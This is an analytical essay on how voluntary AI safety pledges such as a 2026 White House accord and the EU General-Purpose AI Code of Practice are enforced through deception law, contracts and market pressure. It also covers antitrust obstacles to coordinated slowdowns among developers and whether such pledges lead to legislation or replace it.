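A voluntary promise can gain legal force without any new law. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the Commission's test, a company deceives people if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

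Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor oversees its models, but the auditor has left and not been replaced. No law required the developer to hire an auditor, but it still may not sell subscriptions by claiming to have one. The accord strengthens the case against the developer because it says companies should develop their technology in a way that builds trust with customers. The developer would then find it hard to argue that customers were never supposed to rely on the accord.

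The usual remedy is an order that the company accepts in a settlement. The order forbids further deception, often for twenty years, and may require regular outside assessments. A first offence normally brings no fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the Commission's practice of going straight to court to recover customers' money. A company that violates the order can be fined heavily. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the Commission accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue.

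Vague promises are hard to enforce in this way. The accord calls for "robust" internal controls, and a company's lawyers can defend almost any control as robust. The Commission could, however, check whether the deadlines agreed in December were met.

The more serious limit is that deception law punishes developers for misleading people about a promise, but not for giving it up. Anthropic announced openly in February that it no longer promised to pause training, and a customer who subscribed in March could hardly claim to have relied on the old policy. The law therefore deters developers from pretending to belong to a moral community but doesn't stop them from leaving it.

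Only the Commission can enforce the Federal Trade Commission Act, but the states have similar laws, some of which let private parties sue. In 1998 a Californian activist sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's supreme court allowed the case to go ahead, and Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million. Since January 2026 California has also forbidden large frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

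People abroad gain little from this. Since 2006 the Commission has been able to seek repayment for foreign victims of a deceptive practice in some cases, such as when important parts of the conduct happened in the United States. But deception law protects people whom a statement might have misled, who are mostly customers, and does not cover strangers harmed by the model.

It is not yet clear how far the Commission will go. Baker Botts reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson is also one of four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, the government's new coordinating group for AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The official best placed to treat a broken accord as deception is therefore also on the administration's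 team for working with the companies. He will know about a missed deadline sooner than most people, but he may be reluctant to discredit an agreement that his president signed.

### Codes and contracts that make a norm hard to refuse

In Europe, the law came before the voluntary text. The AI Act gives little detail on how developers should assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, adds detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For example, the Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting a serious incident, but the Code gives signatories two days to make a first report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

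A developer that signs the Code can point to it as evidence that it complies with the Act, though signing does not protect a developer that ignores its commitments. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties, but it has to persuade the AI Office by other means that it complies, and it can expect more questions. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

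The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 had more than two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

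A year later Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord. This suggests that a designer should be careful about reading a long list of signatures as a sign of strength. It does not prove that the companies only sign what nobody can enforce, because the two texts differ in content and the accord has no rules on copyright.

American criminal law may begin to reward voluntary measures in a similar way. On 3 December the Department of Justice announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programmes for AI. The guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what a system may do by itself (STL.News, *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk*, 2026). A company that hires a real auditor under the accord could cite the audit to a prosecutor deciding whether to charge it.

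Buyers can make a norm compulsory without a prosecutor. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card companies issued a common security standard for businesses that handle card details. Businesses had to agree to it in their contracts, and a shop that ignored it could lose the ability to take cards, a heavier penalty for most shops than a fine. A hospital group could similarly require every developer it buys from to have an outside auditor and share the auditor's report. A developer that dismissed its auditor would lose the contract, even though the accord sets no penalty for doing so.

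Lenders can also impose standards on borrowers. In 2003 ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, under which they finance large projects such as dams and mines only if the borrower meets certain social and environmental standards, which the banks write into the loan agreement. An AI developer that borrows billions for a data centre could face a similar clause on safety.

Insurers are less predictable. They made membership necessary in the engineers' example, but they can also refuse to cover a risk, and then they have no reason to send an inspector. In January 2026 Verisk, a firm that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

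All these contracts protect only what the buyer, lender or insurer cares about, which for a bank is mainly getting its loan back.

### When competition law stands in the way

In the United States, developers that promise each other to pause may be breaking the law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. They condemn a bare agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output, whatever its effect. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they use the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. A court could see an agreement among developers to slow down as a limit on output, and then the safety reasons would probably not make it lawful.

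The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that forbade members to compete on price for contracts, on the grounds that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck the rule down. The court reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who thought competition too dangerous in some industry should take the argument to Congress.

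In September Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

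The developers have reason to be unsure which agreements are safe. The government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but it withdrew them in December 2024. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice asked for comments on new ones in early 2026 and had issued no replacement by July (aicentral, a newsletter critical of the developers, gives this history in *The “Safety” Cartel*). New guidelines would solve only part of the problem, because they would cover only when the government will sue. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case collects three times the damage.

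Such a lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four paying subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing on a slowdown that would give customers less for their money. (SpaceXAI is xAI's newer name.) The subscribers want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to "collective restraint" but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their main evidence is that the heads of rival companies publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They will have to convince the court that this amounts to an agreement between the companies rather than just support for the essay.

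Some officials in both parties oppose an exemption. Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could shut out new competitors. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two leading antitrust officials in the Biden administration, think existing law is sufficient. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Kanter thinks legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because nothing forbids it. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

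Much of this argument is about two different activities, sharing warnings and agreeing to pause. If OpenAI tells Anthropic about a new way around a model's safeguards, the exchange resembles the sharing of cyber threats, which the two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause problems. If the two companies agree that neither will release its next model before April, they are jointly making a decision that competitors are supposed to make separately. Mondaq makes this distinction. Kanter and Amodei can both be partly right because the developers need no exemption to warn each other but may well need one to pause together.

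I think AI developers should not get a general exemption from antitrust law to agree on slowing down. It would let a few companies decide in private how fast everyone receives a technology, with no one representing their subscribers or the people at risk. A law that slows all developers equally would avoid the problem, because obeying a statute is not conspiracy, and American law lets competitors lobby together for such a statute. Passing a law takes longer than reaching a private agreement, so in an emergency a temporary exemption might be defensible for a pause that a public body has approved and can end.

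Most of the experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought regulating frontier models in advance would be the best policy. The department was reportedly considering guidance, and its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. By mid-November the developers had no exemption and the lawsuit was still unresolved.

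The accord commits the six companies to regular meetings on standards, which Crowell & Moring think may themselves raise antitrust concerns. The president has asked these competitors to police each other, but an official on his own task force is suspicious of them for wanting to do so.

### Removing one form at a time

To find out which forms a hybrid agreement depends on, a designer can imagine it without one of them and ask whether others could still penalise a member for dropping the obligation.

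| Form removed | White House accord | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Moral (nobody criticises a breach) | Fails, because a company can withdraw openly at no cost | Survives, because the AI Act's duties remain |
| Legal (no deception law, no AI Act) | Survives, but lying about compliance becomes cheaper | Shrinks to a pledge |
| Political (no joint meetings or public bodies to revise the text) | Survives in outline, without common standards | Survives until the technology outgrows it |
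| Economic (no customers or market to lose) | Survives, but criticism hurts less | Fails for developers with nothing to seize in Europe |

The accord depends on the moral form. Without public criticism, Meta could announce tomorrow that it was dismissing its auditor, and no regulator or customer contract would stop it. The other forms only make the criticism more accurate or more painful.

The Code combines a legal form and an economic one, and each depends on the other. An American developer takes the Commission's orders seriously because it wants to sell in Europe, and the European market has this effect only because a law controls who may sell there. If either the law or the appeal of the market disappeared, the Code would lose most of its force. A hybrid of two forms can therefore be more fragile than it looks.

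Combining two forms makes an obligation more secure if either form would be enough on its own. Suppose a statute required developers to report break-ins within 72 hours, and hospital groups also wrote the rule into their contracts with developers. If a new government repealed the statute, the hospitals could still cancel their contracts with a developer that broke the rule. The regulator could likewise still fine the developer if the hospitals lost interest in enforcing it.

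The test works best for predicting what would happen after the next breach. It is less reliable over a decade, because the forms influence each other. If Europeans stopped caring about what AI models do, the AI Act would stay in force for a while, but their representatives would have little reason to defend it against the next round of lobbying.

### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

On one view, the four forms are stages. Companies try out a commitment, everyone learns what is practical, and the legislature then requires the same of companies that would not have volunteered. Safety frameworks followed this path. Anthropic published one voluntarily in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised theirs in 2024, and California and New York then passed laws requiring large developers to publish them.

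The accord could be the next to become law. Crowell & Moring note that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the same principles, and that California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors. The developers say they want rules made in this way. When Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models in June, OpenAI's statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), called for safety frameworks to develop "through democratic institutions".

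The stages can also run backwards, as they did when the US federal government went from voluntary pledges to a mandate and back in three years. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on promises that 15 companies had made that year, according to the White House (2024). It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Seventeen months later, according to PPC Land, he brought back a review of models before release but made it voluntary.

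The other view is that pledges and laws are substitutes. A company that fears regulation makes a promise, the pressure on politicians eases, and they never pass the law. For example, when US senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993 and threatened to legislate, the industry set up its own ratings board and Congress dropped the matter. California later banned the sale of violent games to children, but the Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2011, partly because the voluntary ratings already achieved most of what the ban was meant to do. The ratings were effective because large shops refused to stock unrated games.

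The chemical industry's experience was worse. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers launched Responsible Care, a programme that at first had no penalty for members that did nothing. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it.

Some direct evidence suggests that the accord is a substitute for regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump spoke of self-policing and has resisted calls for new rules. The accord's promise to consider future laws "over time" has no deadline, so nobody can break it.

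I find the stages view better at predicting what future laws will say, because legislators copy from pledges. The wording already exists, and companies can hardly call their own promises unworkable. But I think the substitutes view better predicts when laws will come, since a pledge gives a government that dislikes regulation a reason to wait. The two views differ most clearly on what follows a failed pledge. If pledges are stages, failure should lead to a law. In Washington, the patchy record of the 2023 commitments has so far led to another pledge, while several states have passed laws.

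What happens to those state laws is therefore a better sign of the accord's role than its wording. If Congress overrides them and offers only the accord in their place, a voluntary text will have replaced rules that an attorney general could enforce. If Congress instead makes the four layers legal duties and lets the states keep their reporting rules, the accord will have been a step toward binding law.

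A legislature can keep a pledge from delaying a law by passing the law first and suspending it. Congress could enact the four layers now, with penalties only for companies that miss the accord's own deadlines. A signatory that intends to have an auditor by 31 December would be no worse off under this law.
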